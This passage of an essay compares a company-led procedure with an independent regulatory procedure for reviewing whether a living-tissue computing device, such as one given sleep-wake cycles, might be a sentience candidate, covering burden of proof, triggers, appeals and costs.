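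The burden of proof could also shift during a review. Anyone who wanted a review would first have to show that the device had some feature on an agreed list. The company would then have to show that its precautions were adequate. Neither side would have to prove anything about the device's inner life.

### The example device under two procedures

If the engineers adopt the software that prolongs the tissue's life by giving it sleep-wake cycles, the device may become a sentience candidate under Birch's brainstem rule, and what happens next depends on who is in charge.

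The 2023 paper does not set out a procedure, so the maker-led procedure below is one way to put its approach into practice. The independent procedure combines several of Birch's proposals with the advocate and the shifting burden of proof. Birch wants governments to license companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing artificial sentience candidates. He proposes this for AI companies, but the reasoning applies equally to a company that might produce a candidate from living tissue.

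| | Maker-led procedure | Independent procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof | Critics must show that the device is probably sentient | Someone must show that a listed feature is present, and the company must then show that its precautions are adequate |
| What triggers a review | A sign that the company considers reliable | Any listed feature, such as sleep-wake cycles, or a large increase in size |
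| Who carries it out | Staff and advisers whom the company chooses | Experts with no stake in the company, with the advocate taking part |
| What happens meanwhile | The rental continues | The company silences the tissue |
| Who can reverse the decision | The company | The regulator if the evidence changes, a court on appeal, or parliament by changing the rules |

Under the maker-led procedure, the engineers tell their managers, who consult an ethicist. The ethicist says that no measure of consciousness works reliably in a dish, so the managers conclude that there is no evidence of a problem and leave the software on because it saves money. A conscientious company might instead switch it off that day and publish the recordings, faster than any regulator could act. But nothing would require it to, and customers might never hear about the change. If the managers later suspected they had been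 wrong, they would have to admit that they might have been renting out something that could suffer.

Under the independent procedure, the company must report the change and silence the tissue because its license lists sleep-wake cycles as a trigger. The experts examine the recordings and decide whether the software regulates arousal as a brainstem would. If it does, the company must follow rules for this type of device that a citizens' panel recommended and parliament approved, so 150 citizens don't have to be assembled for every machine. The company can also remove the software, show that the cycles have stopped and return the device to service. The company or the advocate can appeal if the experts decide against them.

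The independent procedure is slower and more expensive, and if the tissue feels nothing, as is likely with present devices, no one benefits from the extra time and expense. It also relies on the company to report what its engineers find. A company could avoid a review by describing the new software as a maintenance schedule and never looking for sleep-wake cycles. The regulator would therefore need the power to inspect the recordings without warning, and might have to require all license holders to keep them.

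The regulator could keep costs down by matching the requirements to the device. A university with a few flat cultures might only need to fill in a short form and report major changes, while a company that linked a hundred organoids would face inspections. The regulator should also review the list of triggers regularly and remove any that prove unrelated to sentience. Otherwise the company would keep paying for useless precautions and would have good reason to stop taking the procedure seriously.
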